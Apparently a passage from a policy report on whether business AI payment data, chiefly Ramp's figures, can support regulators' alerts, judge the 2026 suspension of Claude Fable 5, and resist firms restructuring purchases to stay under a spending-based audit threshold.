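Payment data serve the first task best, but even for that task a regulator should not set an alert at an exact level. Ramp put adoption in retail at 49.9% in September 2026, and late receipts commonly change its published rates by about 0.3 points, so a revision alone could trigger an alert set at 50%. Requiring the rate to stay above 50% for three months would be safer.

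Dependence is harder to measure. Ramp reported that Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to 23 October. An alert set at 60% would have gone off, although the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by only about one point in October. A few large customers could have caused most of the rise in spending share. Payment data can also miss dependence, as with the insurers that bought the same model through cloud platforms and other software. A supervisor would probably need named records for this task, because a dominance rule could block publication of spending by sector and provider.

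To detect a surge, a regulator needs to know how fast spending normally grows. Ramp (2026) found that businesses' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, an average increase of about 12% a month. An alert set at 10% monthly growth would have gone off in a typical month that year. By October 2026, monthly growth had slowed to 1.65%, according to Kharazian, so the same alert might have missed a real surge among a smaller group of firms. A better rule would compare each month's growth with that of the previous few months.

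The regulator would also have to wait for revisions, like the one that apparently turned August's fall in spending by the top 1% into a rise. Token counts could show whether use had changed.

Payments are least reliable for checking a named firm, especially for clearing it of suspicion. Suppose 100 clinics tell a regulator that they do not use AI in patient care, and 20 of them are wrong. Payment records might flag 12 of those 20, along with eight of the other 80 because a receptionist tried a chatbot. Only 12 of the 20 flagged clinics would be using AI in patient care, as would eight of the 80 unflagged ones. A flag would justify an inspection, but an absence of payments would not rule out AI use.

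Public accusations based on such flags could do harm. Atkinson and O'Bryan raise this concern about their own signal, traces of AI writing in government documents. They recommend that public reports emphasise uncertainty, overall trends and supporting evidence. This advice applies equally to payment data.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order in June 2026 can be used to test the fourth task, measuring the response to an event. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable general-use model, on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers to comply, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company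 did this because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Ramp published these figures for the months before, during and after the suspension, shown here as first released:

| | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
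| Median AI spending per employee, paying firms | $11.38 | $10.59 | $11.95 |

The adoption rates show no clear sign of the suspension. Anthropic's rate rose by 1.4 points in June, while OpenAI's barely changed. Anthropic had gained 2.5 points in May, but its growth slowed further in July, after Fable 5 returned. Median spending fell by 7% in June and recovered in July, possibly because firms had postponed purchases. However, most firms' subscription fees would not have changed when one model disappeared, and new customers with small bills could also have lowered the median.

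Payment data could easily have missed a large change in the use of Fable 5. A firm that switched from Fable 5 to another Claude model still counted as an Anthropic customer. The suspension also lasted less than three weeks, and a firm that paid Anthropic on 1 June counted for the whole month.

The likely effect on spending was small too. Ramp found that during roughly its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models. Had its share of spending been the same in June, losing it for 18 of the 30 days would have cut that month's spending on Anthropic by at most 7%, and by less if customers moved to other Claude models. Ramp later revised its July spending figure for the top 1% of firms by nearly 8%, so ordinary revisions could hide an effect of this size.

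The recovery is also hard to measure because billing changed. Several subscription plans included some use of Fable 5 until 7 July, after which customers had to buy usage credits. Payments could therefore have risen in July even if use had not. Fable 5 also returned to the cloud platforms on a separate schedule, so not all customers regained access on the same day.

Daily token counts would be a much better source. Ramp's token product records daily use, so Ramp could check whether firms that lost Fable 5 moved to other Claude models, switched to OpenAI or used less AI. It would still have only three days of data from before the suspension, too few to establish normal use. It would help to compare firms that tried Fable 5 in those three days with similar firms that did not, although early users were probably unusually keen on AI.

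Monthly payment data can show larger shocks. The ONS found that payments in the British motor industry fell in September 2025, when a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, in line with a 28.6% drop in the industry's output. The loss of an entire AI provider for several weeks might also show up in the data, but payments by firms on fixed annual fees would not change.

### Avoiding a spending threshold

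If a law tied duties to AI spending, firms would have a reason to change how they pay. Suppose every firm that spends more than $1 million a year on AI must commission a safety audit, and a hospital group spends $1.2 million on a provider's API. It could get below the threshold in several ways without sending fewer requests:

| Change | Recorded AI spending |
|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries each buy half | $600,000 each |
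| A cloud company supplies a third of the tokens under a general contract | $800,000 |
| The provider cuts its token price by 20% and charges the difference as a support fee | $960,000 |
| The group moves a $250,000 credit purchase from December to January | $950,000 this year |

Falling token prices would also push firms below the threshold, even if they were not trying to avoid it. The regulator could lower the threshold each year, but the right adjustment would depend on which models firms used.

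Reports from several parties would make avoidance harder. If the provider and the cloud company both reported their sales by customer, the regulator could add up the group's purchases under its parent company's identifier. It could also use token counts to see that use had not changed when the provider relabelled part of its price or the group delayed a purchase. To hide the full amount, the buyer and every seller would have to submit matching false reports. A seller that left out revenue might also have to mislead its investors or the tax authorities.

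These reports work less well when buyer and seller both benefit from restructuring a contract. A provider might do so to save a large customer the cost of an audit, and every report about the new contract could be accurate. The regulator may also be unable to compel reports from foreign resellers, and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no token seller to report on it. A regulator could reduce the incentive to avoid the threshold by using payments only to decide which firms to examine, and basing the audit duty on what the system does, such as deciding which patients a doctor sees first.
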